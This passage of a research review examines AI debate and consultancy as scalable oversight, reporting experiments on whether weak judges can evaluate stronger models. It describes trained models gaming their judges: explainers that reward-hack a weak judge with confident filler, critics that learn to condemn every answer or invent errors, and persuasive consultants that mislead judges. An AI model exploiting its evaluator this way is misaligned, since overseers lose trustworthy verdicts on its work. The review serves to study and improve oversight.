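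All these judges had learned from random cells and treated whatever they saw as a random sample. In a second round, the judge instead trained on the evidence that players selected under each protocol, and it could see the class they claimed. On MNIST, consultancy reached 94.4%, and the various forms of debate reached between 88.3% and 94.1%. The judge mostly adopted the consultant's claim, which was usually true because the judge had learned to give less credence to false claims that the cells could disprove.

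Yudkowsky's coin flips pose the same problem, because the judge has to account for how the speaker chose what to report. A judge that has learned to do this can cope with a strong explainer on its own, at least with pictures this simple. But it needs correct answers to learn from, and nobody has those for the questions where oversight matters most. Images may also understate what debate can do, because four random cells already favour the right class, whereas a few random lines from a book rarely answer a question about it.

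### Persuasive debaters and persuasive consultants

Experiments with text had already shown different results for the two protocols. In 2024, Khan and colleagues made their explainers more persuasive without retraining them. In their main method, best-of-N sampling, the model writes N versions of an argument, and a second model picks the one most likely to convince a judge. They applied this and a similar method to four language models to create 20 debaters, which competed in a tournament judged by GPT-4-Turbo.

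They rated the debaters on the Elo scale used in chess, giving each one rating for defending right answers and another for defending wrong ones. If two copies of a debater meet, the judge should pick the right answer with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E_wrong − E_right)/400))

Better debaters made the judge more accurate because models were more persuasive when they defended the right answer, and this advantage grew with their overall persuasiveness. If both sides had equal ratings, the judge would have a 50% chance of choosing the right answer. A 200-point lead for the right side would raise that chance to 76%.

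The strongest set-up used GPT-4-Turbo with the best of 16 arguments:

| Judges | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

When consultants chose from more candidate arguments, however, the judge became less accurate. The extra choice helped consultants defending wrong answers more than those defending right ones.

Some of this decline is built into consultancy. If a consultant convinces the judge at rate r when it argues for the correct answer and at rate w when it argues for the wrong one, its win rate over both assignments is (r + w)/2 and the judge's accuracy is (r + 1 − w)/2. A consultant that wins 70% of the time therefore leaves the judge at most 80% accurate. At a win rate of 90%, the limit is 60%, and a consultant that always wins leaves the judge at 50%. Debate has no such ceiling, because two copies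 of the same debater each win half the time, however persuasive they become. But the model judges, at 54% accuracy, were far enough below the ceiling that better consultants could have made them more accurate, and the ceiling doesn't explain why they didn't.

Khan's judges could not read the story, but a tool marked every quotation that matched it exactly, and the judges were told to trust only those. The debater defending the correct answer presumably had more to quote. This may be why truth had such an advantage, and it limits how far the result applies. Later that year, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues included tasks without this information gap and got more mixed results. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), debate without such a gap does not significantly outperform asking the weak judge directly. It also mentions Irving and Askell's suggestion that debate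 helps only judges above some minimum level of capability.

### People questioning a consultant

Being able to question an AI consultant does not protect people from being misled by it. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) recruited 68 people to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true or false. Experts had checked the claims against scientific articles. Participants gave a verdict before and after three rounds with either one GPT-4o consultant, which defended a randomly assigned side, or two GPT-4o debaters. They could question the models in both cases.

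Over 448 sessions of each kind, debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. Consultancy left it almost unchanged, at 61.4% before and 60.0% after, but many verdicts changed in both directions. The counts that Rahman and colleagues give are detailed enough to work out how often the judge disagreed with the consultant's side before and after the conversation:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Judge rejects the consultant's side when it is wrong (CRR) | 61% | 37% |
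| Judge rejects the consultant's side when it is right (IRR) | 38% | 16% |
| d' | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| c | 0.0 | −0.7 |

This is plausibility capture again, and the drop in the criterion is larger than the average drop in JUPE. People became much readier to accept whatever the consultant defended, but hardly better at telling when it was right. Consultants who were right corrected 62 of the 83 judges who had started out wrong, while consultants who were wrong misled 71 of the 140 who had started out right. Correct consultants were thus more convincing, but more judges could be misled than corrected. The results also depended on what the judges already believed about the pandemic.

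Rahman and colleagues then used models as judges instead of people. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model than GPT-4o, judged GPT-4o's debates as well as GPT-4o itself did, with 70.7% accuracy against 69.8%. After consultancy with a single GPT-4o consultant, Qwen's accuracy was 19 points lower, at about 52%, which is barely better than always believing the consultant.

### Training on the judge's verdicts

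Best-of-N sampling can only pick from arguments the model would write anyway, whereas reinforcement learning changes the model. After many rounds of training, the model may write arguments it would almost never have written at the start, including ones that exploit a weakness in the judge.

In an early test, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) trained debaters on questions about long stories like the ones Khan's group used. The debaters learned from pairs of arguments and a judge model's preference between them. Judges were about 4% more accurate with the trained debaters. Training consultants to persuade a judge brought no such gain.

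More recent work mostly lets the explainer choose its own answer and measures how often that answer is right. Developers who train with a judge usually care about this most, because they will deploy the model's answers without the debate. But the explainer's accuracy is different from how well informed the judge is, and one can improve without the other.

Even without training, selecting the answers a judge likes best can make them less accurate. In Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 programming, logic-puzzle and proof questions, and a weaker open model, Qwen3.6-35B, scored them. On the puzzles, picking the judge's favorite solution from increasingly large pools raised accuracy by about 20 points. On the programming questions, it raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. This drop disappeared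 when a critic commented on each solution before the judge scored it. Also selecting the most effective critiques made no measurable difference. With so few questions, the experiment could detect only large effects.

### Better answers, worse verdicts

*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest case in which the two measures diverge. One copy of Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, acted as the explainer and proposed solutions to competition mathematics problems. Another copy acted as the critic. Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model from Meta, judged whether each solution was valid. The explainer earned reward when the judge accepted its solution, the critic earned reward when the judge rejected it, and both learned from the results.

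For comparison, Wells and colleagues trained one explainer without a critic and another directly on the correct answers. Accuracy on new problems rose in every run. With the weak judge, both forms of debate ended with higher accuracy than the explainer without a critic, but lower accuracy than the one trained on correct answers. When the judge was a copy of Qwen3-30B, the runs ended with similar accuracy because that judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly from the start.

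Meanwhile, in the longer form of debate, where the critic also had the last word, the weak judge's share of correct verdicts dropped sharply after the first 50 training steps. The judge was rejecting more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language, and the judge deferred to it. The same thing happened more slowly with the stronger judge.

The training method suggests why answers can improve even as the judge's verdicts on them get worse. It compares eight attempts at the same problem and rewards each one relative to their average. Suppose the judge used to accept 80% of right solutions and 40% of wrong ones, and now accepts 20% and 10%. On an even mix, its accuracy has fallen from 70% to 55%. But right solutions still earn more reward than the average attempt, so training still favours them. A critic that makes the judge harsher on everything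 therefore does limited damage to the explainer's training. It would do far more damage if it stopped the judge from preferring right solutions.

Each result comes from a single run, and Wells and colleagues say they refined the debate prompts more than the prompts for the explainer without a critic. They describe the findings as preliminary evidence. They attribute the critic's behaviour to the rules of the game, which always reward it for a rejection and never for honesty.

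### Slowing the exploitation of a weak judge

In Wells's experiment, the critic exploited the judge. An explainer without a critic can also do this, and its answers then get worse. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem at a larger scale. RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) is RLHF with a model instead of a human as the rater, and reward hacking is learning to exploit the rater's errors. The paper cites an earlier finding by Wen and colleagues that RLHF can encourage outputs that are convincing but factually flawed.

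Their explainer was a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge could solve 67% of the new mathematics problems on its own. The explainer solved slightly fewer at first but soon overtook the judge. In the debate runs, the same model also played a critic, which saw the solution and could respond in at most 50, 100 or 150 words. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The explainer's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

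Without a critic, the explainer's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The judge rewarded confident commentary unrelated to the mathematics, so the explainer learned to fill its solutions with it. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With a critic, accuracy levelled off at its peak and the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before.

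| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge only | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closes about 45% of the gap between the other two rows. Kenton and colleagues put more weight on accuracy having stayed high. Someone training on problems without known answers can't see when accuracy peaks, so they can't tell when to stop.

Slower training may have only delayed a decline in the debate runs, which used a learning rate four times lower and trained the explainer's solutions on only half of each batch. However, matches between earlier and later versions of the two players suggest that both had stopped improving well before the end, so the debate runs seem to have stabilized rather than just trained more slowly.

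Kenton and colleagues measure the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when the verdicts match the truth perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated to it. The coefficient can drop when a judge only becomes more lenient. For the invented judge from the start of this report, it falls from 0.41 to 0.38 with explanations, although d' stays the same. In the runs without a critic, however, the answers themselves got worse, which a shift in leniency alone would not readily explain.

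To widen the capability gap, Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning before it answered and limited it to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the explainer then learned to exploit the judge sooner. One critique helped, and adding a rebuttal from the explainer helped more, bringing accuracy almost back to the level the normal judge reached with one critique. The normal judge had gained nothing from the extra round.

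One finding suggests that a weak judge is persuaded so easily because persuasion is easier to learn than mathematics. When Kenton and colleagues cut the training set to a fifth of its size, the explainer trained on correct answers did much worse on new problems, while the explainer trained on the judge's verdicts lost less of its reward. The researchers suspect that the judge makes the same kinds of errors on every question, so a trick learned on a few problems works on the rest, whereas each problem needs its own mathematics.

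Early in training, however, correct answers have an advantage. In another test, the explainer was instructed to give wrong answers, and its accuracy started very low. Training soon overrode the instructions, with or without a critic, apparently because solving the problem was the easiest way to win the judge's votes. An explainer seems to learn to give correct answers as long as doing so wins more votes than exploiting the judge.

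### Does the critic inform the judge?

Debate training did not make the critics honest here either. When the judge was weak, they bluffed and invented errors. In early trials without a word limit, they wrote at great length and won almost every time. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post about the same research that accuracy then collapsed. They compare a good critic to a highly motivated defence attorney, who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. On this view, it doesn't matter if the critic misleads the judge as long as the explainer's first answer improves, because developers will discard the rest of the debate. They admit the word limit may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

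That argument works for training, but it doesn't help a judge who has to decide on a single answer, such as a person reading a model's advice. If a critic attacks every answer, its attacks give the judge no information about this one. Even for training, it is unclear how good the critic has to be. Kenton and colleagues did no better with an untrained critic than with none, whereas Arcadia Alignment got most of the benefit from an untrained critic. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) finds that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

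To test whether a strong model with an incentive to be truthful could inform a weak judge, Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic whenever the judge reached the correct verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong. In a parallel run, the critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well, so it was capable of identifying correct solutions. But it was slow to learn how to persuade the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have been too resistant to changing its initial verdict.

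Theory gives some support to the first explanation. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) shows mathematically that even slight noise in a judge's feedback can reduce accuracy disproportionately, and that having the debaters compete can be worse than having them cooperate. The truthful critic is close to a cooperating partner, and its slow progress suggests that a truthful explainer doesn't make up for an unreliable judge.

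## When does hearing an opposing argument help a weak judge?

A critic trained only to get answers rejected learns to call every answer wrong. A developer could instead use an untrained critic and let it agree with the answer when it finds no fault. Such a critic can help only if it gives the judge something the judge lacks, which in early experiments was mostly text hidden from the judge. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that people judged less accurately with one consultant than with two debaters, often because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Their judges, like Khan's, could not read the passage, so an opponent could help by quoting what the other side had left out.

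Elasky and colleagues chose tasks like those Kenton's group had added, with no hidden text. Their judge sees the whole problem and proposed solution, so the critic can only point out what the judge has overlooked.

### A critic that may agree

In this version of debate, a strong model called the proposer writes a solution and argues for it. A second copy of the same model, the critic, reads the solution and decides for itself whether to agree. Both speak in two more rounds, and then a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. The baseline for comparison is open consultancy, with the proposer as consultant. Open consultancy is harder to beat than assigned consultancy, because the consultant never has to argue for an answer it would reject.

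The tasks were 976 programming problems, where a solution had to pass hidden tests, and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Each puzzle shows a rule through a few pairs of grids, and the solver must apply that rule to a new grid and get every cell right.

Elasky and colleagues score the judge by macro-F1. For right answers, precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that the judge accepts. F1 combines the two:

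F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The same formula gives an F1 for wrong answers, with rejections in place of acceptances, and macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. Macro-F1 penalises a judge that gives the same verdict every time. If 60.8% of the solutions are right, a judge that accepts them all is 60.8% accurate, but its macro-F1 is only 0.378 because its F1 for wrong answers is zero.

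### Three pairings gained and two did not

Each pairing matched a stronger debater with a weaker judge from the same model family. The table shows how debate changed the results relative to open consultancy. Elasky and colleagues report errors as shares of all answers, so the rejection rates here are converted from their figures and are only approximate for the last pairing.

| Debater and judge | Task | Macro-F1, points | CRR | IRR |
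|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 51% → 78% | 1% → 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 30% → 53% | 4% → 1% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 39% → 67% | 5% → 5% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 58% → 58% | 7% → 5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 62% → 57% | 16% → 12% |

In the first three pairings, judges rejected many more wrong solutions and hardly any more right ones. The share of all solutions that were wrong but accepted fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. The small changes in the last two rows could be due to chance, though the experiment can only rule out gains larger than about 3 to 5 points.

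Macro-F1 alone could not show whether the judges had become better informed because, like the Matthews coefficient, it can fall when a judge merely becomes more lenient. For the invented judge at the start of this report, it drops from 0.70 to 0.65. A commenter on a later post by the same group raised this problem, since consultancy makes judges more lenient. The group replied by reporting Youden's J, and the gains remained. Youden's J is the CRR minus the IRR, so it is zero for any judge that guesses at random. For Qwen3.5-35B, the judge with the most data among the three that improved, d' rises from about 1.4 to 2.1. Unlike the plain explanations in JUPE, the critic helped this judge tell right answers from wrong ones.

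On the puzzles, the proposer's own explanation was also informative. Opus 4.5 rejected 35% of right solutions when it saw only the finished grid, but 4% when it also saw the explanation, because a stated rule is easier to check than to discover. But the explanation also reduced its rejection of wrong solutions from about 60% to 30%. Adding the critic reversed most of that fall, and Opus still accepted nearly all the right solutions.

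Debate's gain over consultancy on code depends partly on the wording of the judge's prompt. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to trace the code itself. With a simpler prompt, Qwen3.5-35B's macro-F1 rose from 0.692 to 0.774 under consultancy but only from 0.833 to 0.847 under debate, which cut the gain from 14.0 points to 7.3. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 as the more reliable estimate.

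Being told to be sceptical apparently made this judge invent faults. In one debate, the proposer and critic agreed on a correct program, but the judge claimed that it overwrote the last item of a list whenever an index was −1. The line just above the supposed error prevents this. The group did not rerun the puzzles with a simpler prompt, so those two gains may be overstated as well.

### A better critic and a judge that checks

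Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. Their error counts can be used to compare the judge's accuracy with the critic's. "Judge alone" means the judge saw the problem and the solution but no arguments.

| Debater and judge | Judge alone | Critic | Judge after debate |
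|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 76% | 91% | 92% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 63% | 78% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 78% | 89% | 88% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 83% | 80% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 75% | 76% | 78% |

When the critic was clearly more accurate than the judge, the judge ended up about as accurate as the critic. The gpt-oss critic was slightly less accurate than its judge, so the judge had nothing to gain from it. A critic that is better at solving problems therefore doesn't always help the judge. gpt-oss-120B solves more programming problems than gpt-oss-20B (68% against 59%), but it is no better at spotting a bad solution.

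A critic can also help less when the judge is stronger. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters, debate's gain over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the larger judge did much better with a lone consultant and about the same with a critic. Adding a second consultant instead of a critic, with each consultant defending its own solution, did not measurably help Qwen3.5-35B, and Qwen3-4B did worse with two consultants than with one.

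To see whether judges checked the critic's claims, the group had Claude Opus read samples of correct verdicts and record whether the judge had done its own work, such as tracing the code, working out a puzzle's rule or building a counterexample. Each range in the table covers a version with the full speeches and one without them.

| Judge | Checked, no critic | Checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|
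| Gemini 3 Flash | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Opus 4.5 | 98–100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61–67% | 25–53% |

Adding a critic made gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-4B check less. They treated the critic's opinion as testimony and summarised it. The percentages come from one model's reading, which no human has verified, but the drop for gpt-oss-20B is too large for small samples to explain.

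One problem shows how a critic can prompt useful checking. The task was to build a tree, a branching structure of n connected points, whose branch sizes add up to a given number. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the proposer's program rejected only totals below n. With three points, it would try to build trees for totals of 3 and 4, which are impossible. Without a critic, Qwen3.5-35B traced the program on the examples supplied with the problem, found that they worked and accepted it. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge rederived it, made up a new test case and found that the program failed it.

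gpt-oss-20B had a similar opportunity and missed it. A program printed 4 for an input of 0, where the right answer was 1, and the critic named that very input. The judge drew up a neat table of test results in which the program handled 0 as a special case. There was no such case in the code. The judge accepted the program with a stated confidence of 0.99.

Critics also make mistakes, mostly by endorsing wrong solutions. They objected to a correct solution in fewer than 2% of debates on the puzzles and in between 3% and 11% of debates on code. Many of the code objections included a false step-by-step trace of the program, which a judge that can't run the code may find convincing.

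### Checking or copying?

If judges end up about as accurate as their critics, perhaps they just adopt the critic's verdict. In a June update, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, compare the judges' recall when the critic was right and when it was wrong:

| Judge | Critic right | Critic wrong |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 90% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 88% | 47% |
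| Qwen3-4B | 78% | 52% |

A judge that always copied the critic would score 100% when the critic was right and 0% when it was wrong, so these judges did not copy blindly. But they evidently judged much worse when the critic was wrong. The group suspects that the judges are mostly "rubber stamping" and that most of the benefit comes from the critic's own ability to classify answers.

Part of the drop would occur even if the critic had no influence, because critics tend to be wrong on questions that are also hard for the judge. Better critics are wrong less often, and on harder questions, so Elasky and colleagues warn against comparing judges. Qwen3.5-35B, for example, may not be the most easily misled judge even though it scores lowest with a wrong critic. The critic and judge also come from the same model family, so they may make the same mistakes.

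Even so, the update weakens the claim that debate works because judges check the critic's verdicts. Qwen3.5-35B checked nearly every verdict in the earlier sample, but those verdicts were all correct. When a critic is wrong, the same judge may check only superficially and accept the critic's conclusion. If judges mostly defer to a better classifier, a developer could use the critic's verdict without the judge. The judge is worth keeping only if it catches some of the critic's errors, or if the critic has an incentive to mislead, which this experiment didn't give it.

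The group acknowledges that five pairings are too few to make the two conditions more than a hypothesis. In both pairings that failed to gain, the critic was no better than the judge and the judge stopped checking, so the experiment can't show whether either problem alone would have prevented a gain. The pairings that gained were also the most capable, so a minimum level of general ability would explain the results about as well.

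The update adds three pairings on competition mathematics, with these macro-F1 scores:

| Debater and judge | Solution alone | Consultancy | Critic's opening only | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

The group counts the first two as successes because debate beat consultancy. For gpt-oss-20B, however, the judge scored just as well when it read the solution alone, so debate only undid the harm from the consultant's defence. Only Qwen3.5-35B clearly gained from the critic. A developer deciding whether to add a critic should therefore also test the judge with no arguments.

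Faulty answer keys can distort these comparisons too. In an earlier trial on the BigCodeBench benchmark, debate seemed to make the judge accept 90% of wrong programs, compared with 30% when it saw only the program. Elasky and colleagues blame the benchmark. Their model reviewers found problems in 646 of its 1,140 tasks. One task was to produce a series covering all days between two dates, inclusive, but its tests accepted only a series one day shorter. The debaters wrote correct programs and the judge accepted them, but this counted as an error under the answer key.

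### One critique is enough

In Irving's holiday example, each reply could change the verdict, but on code and puzzles, later replies made almost no difference. In the three pairings that gained, the judges gave the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases, and macro-F1 did not measurably change. A single critique already gives the judge a specific claim to check, so later replies may have little to add.

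Qwen3-4B changed its verdicts more often. The rebuttals turned 104 of its rejections into acceptances and 28 of its acceptances into rejections. More argument again led a weak judge to accept more answers, but its macro-F1 did not improve.

These results concern single verdicts by untrained models. A rebuttal may still matter during training, as it did for Kenton's judge when the judge could not reason before answering.

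If a weak judge has trouble deciding between two sides, the models could try to settle their disagreement first. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a format in which two models work through their differences step by step. When GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 used this format, the weakest judges did 6.3% better on average than with debate, while stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The proposed explanation is that weak judges can follow a consensus more easily than a dispute, whereas stronger ones learn something from the conflict. These results come from only one pair of models. The collaborative format also protects the judge less if both models make the same mistake.

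### Checking a few statements can backfire

A small 2026 experiment found that giving a judge a reliable way to check claims can do harm. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote page-long descriptions of three fictional worlds and 106 questions about them, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read the description and debated the answers for three rounds. The judge, either another copy of the 70B model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B, saw only the debate.

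Before its verdict, the judge could ask a further copy of the 70B model, which had the description, whether the text supported a particular statement from the debate. The answer was "yes", "no" or "not addressed". With three debates per question, the dishonest debater won this often:

| Judge | No checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% |
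| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% |

With two checks, the 70B judge's errors rose from about 6 in 318 debates to about 30, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Some of the smaller rises for the 8B judge could be noise. The 70B judge made no errors in a further run with 20 checks, but that run had only 39 debates, and the judge would probably have made at most one error in them without any checks.

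The two judges mostly made different kinds of errors. In about 60% of the cases where checking changed the 70B judge's verdict from right to wrong, the judge had checked a true or roughly true statement by the honest debater and the fact-checker had answered "no". For instance, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text reported the payment and mentioned no dispute, so the fact-checker should have answered "not addressed". The judge then counted the "no" against the honest debater. A better fact-checker could prevent many of these errors.

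In about 80% of its spoiled verdicts, the 8B judge picked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, had it confirmed, and concluded that this debater was right. A perfect fact-checker would not prevent this mistake. A debater with a wrong answer can still make many true statements, so confirming one is very weak evidence that the debater is right (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). A check is informative only if its result would probably differ depending on which side is right, and the judge must understand the argument well enough to find a statement worth checking. The critic in the tree problem found one for the judge by naming the exact condition that the program got wrong.

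The low error rates without any checks also limit what we can learn from the experiment. A judge that knew nothing about these worlds was right 98% of the time, probably because the wrong answers, or the arguments for them, were easy to recognise. Checks therefore had few mistakes to correct, but could still confuse the judge on the many questions it would otherwise get right.

### Learning from a stronger model's debates

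None of the judges so far were trained on debates, but a weak model can be trained to read them if some correct answers are available. *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) tests this as part of a longer process. Weak-to-strong generalization means training a strong model on a weaker model's labels, in the hope that the strong model will outperform the weaker one.

Two copies of Qwen-14B first argue for opposite answers over three turns. The smaller Qwen-7B then learns to classify answers from the question, the debate and the correct label. It labels a new set of questions, and Qwen-14B trains on those labels. In the best version, four weak models each read a different debate about the same question, and the process averages their predictions. These are the accuracies in per cent on four datasets, covering science questions, two kinds of reading comprehension and human preferences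 between chatbot replies:

| | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA | AnthropicHH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model without debates | 90.0 | 86.0 | 87.5 | 48.8 |
| Strong model, labels from that weak model | 91.5 | 88.0 | 88.2 | 49.5 |
| Strong model, labels from one debate reader | 91.7 | 88.2 | 88.4 | 49.5 |
| Strong model, labels from four debate readers | 92.6 | 88.7 | 88.8 | 50.2 |
| Strong model, correct labels | 93.4 | 89.9 | 89.8 | 50.8 |

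The main measure is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (strong model with correct labels − weak teacher)

On SciQ, the method recovered (92.6 − 90.0) / (93.4 − 90.0), or 76%, of the gap, compared with 44% for plain weak labels. Debate added between 0.6 and 1.1 points of accuracy, and the percentages look impressive because the gaps are small. On AnthropicHH, the method recovered 70% of the gap, but that figure means little because every score is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

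A single debate reader accounted for at most 0.2 points of the gain. Four readers of the same debate did little better, and most of the improvement came from giving each reader a different debate. One debate may contain a misleading argument that a small model can't detect, and averaging over several debates reduces the effect of any one argument. Replacing the debates with one consultant's arguments for a randomly assigned answer gave about the same accuracy as plain weak labels. Debates longer than three turns lowered accuracy, apparently because Qwen-14B couldn't follow them.

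*Explanation, Debate, Align* (Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama, 2024), an earlier paper with a similar title, provides no evidence on whether opposing arguments help a weak judge, because none of its reported experiments includes a debate. It proposes a training method that uses a judge's score of a strong model's explanation relative to a weak model's, but the experiments test other techniques, such as rewarding a student for confidence in its own predictions.

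### When one side has the better advocate

In most of these debates, copies of one model face each other, so neither side has the more skilful advocate. In court, one party may have a much better lawyer, and often there is no agreed right answer. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) studied language models as judges under these conditions. The study used 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one human judge had dissented. Four models of differing skill (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) wrote arguments for both parties. Twenty judge set-ups read the facts and one argument from each side, always written by different models.

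Without an answer key, it is impossible to measure accuracy. Suttle and Lillis instead measure how much the outcome depends on who is arguing. If two advocates meet in n trials and win m₁ and m₂ of them, the judge's persuadability is

|m₁ − m₂| / 2n

Each advocate represents either party at random, so the merits of the cases should even out. A judge unaffected by the advocates' skill would score about 0, and one that always sides with the same advocate scores 0.5.

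Every judge was persuadable to some degree, with persuadability scores from 0.08 to 0.20 when averaged over all pairs of advocates. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won 63% of the time with the least persuadable judge and over 90% with the most persuadable. A non-reasoning version of DeepSeek 3.1 was among the most persuadable judges. Gemini 3 Pro, with its larger reasoning budget, sided with the stronger advocate about two-thirds of the time. Hearing both sides therefore doesn't protect a judge when one side argues much better than the other.

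Some of this influence may be legitimate, because a good advocate can raise a point that the judge would have missed. To test this, Suttle and Lillis gave the advocates a summary of the legal arguments from the real case. If weaker advocates were losing because they lacked good points, the summary should have helped them catch up. The scores hardly changed for most judges, which suggests that the stronger advocates won more through their presentation than their choice of points. But the weaker advocates may also have made poorer use of the summary.

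A judge may be hard to persuade, and so score low, because it has analysed the case for itself, or because it can't tell a strong argument from a weak one and decides at random or by the order in which the parties appear. The lowest score, 0.08, belongs to a small model, and all ten set-ups with large models scored at least 0.095. In further trials, Suttle and Lillis varied the order of the parties and had judges hear only one side. They found evidence that at least some of the judges that looked hard to persuade were failing to tell stronger arguments from weaker ones.

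## Do judges notice when an explanation is inconsistent?

All 14 judges in JUPE became stricter when an answer came with another question's reasoning, so judges can notice an obvious mismatch. An explainer defending an answer will rarely make a mistake that obvious. A judge that can't solve the problem can still look for subtler inconsistencies by checking whether the explanation contradicts itself, the answer, the evidence, or the same model's other explanations.

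Suppose the explainer claims that 221 is a prime number. It isn't (221 = 13 × 17), but the judge doesn't know how to test for primes. For each comparison, the table gives a check the judge could still make and an explanation that would pass it.

| Compare the explanation with | What the judge can check | A passing explanation for "221 is prime" |
|---|---|---|
| Itself | Do any two statements conflict? | A number is prime if 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 don't divide it, and none of them divides 221. |
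| The answer | With the answer hidden, which answer does the text suggest? | 221 is odd and ends in 1, like many primes. |
| The evidence | Are the stated facts correct? | Dividing 221 by 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 leaves remainders of 1, 2, 1, 4 and 1. |
| Other explanations by the model | Does the model give the same answer when asked again? | The model always stops testing at 11, so it calls 221 prime every time. |

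One explanation could pass all four checks, as long as it never mentions 13.

Failing a consistency check is usually stronger evidence than passing one. Suppose a judge finds contradictions in 5% of explanations for right answers and in 30% of explanations for wrong ones. If it starts with a 50% probability that an answer is right, finding a contradiction should lower that to 14%. Finding none should raise it only to 58%, because the judge also finds none in most explanations for wrong answers.

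### Contradictions that models overlook

Some models miss contradictions even when the instructions mention them. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) tested models on contradictory statements about where objects lay on a fictional map. The models had to work out how two of the objects were related or point out that the statements conflicted. Across 380 cases, Llama-3-8B noticed the conflict 9% of the time, GPT-4o 15%, and DeepSeek-R1 58%. OpenAI's o4-mini, a small model trained to reason before answering, noticed it 99% of the time.

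Whether a model reports a contradiction also depends on its task. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) inserted contradictions into the facts of tax problems. When four otherwise accurate models had to solve these problems, they declined to answer at most 15% of the time. In 63–76% of cases, they gave the answer to the original problem as though nothing were wrong. When they had to verify the same inputs, they flagged 75–83% of the contradictions.

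A judge whose prompt asks only for a verdict may therefore overlook contradictions it could find if told to look. But a high flagging rate is useful only if the model doesn't flag sound inputs. The contradictions tested were also in the problem itself, with no explainer to make them less noticeable.

Judges can also repair a faulty argument while reading it. *LogicGraph* (2026) describes a proof that something is "controlled" because it is operational and has dispensers. The rule connecting these facts was available, but the proof never cited it. The language-model judges accepted the proof, but a formal verifier, a program that accepts only steps that follow from the stated premises, rejected it. The missing rule was true, so supplying it did not lead the judges to a false conclusion. But a judge could also supply the missing premise in the argument that stops at 11, and that premise is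 false.

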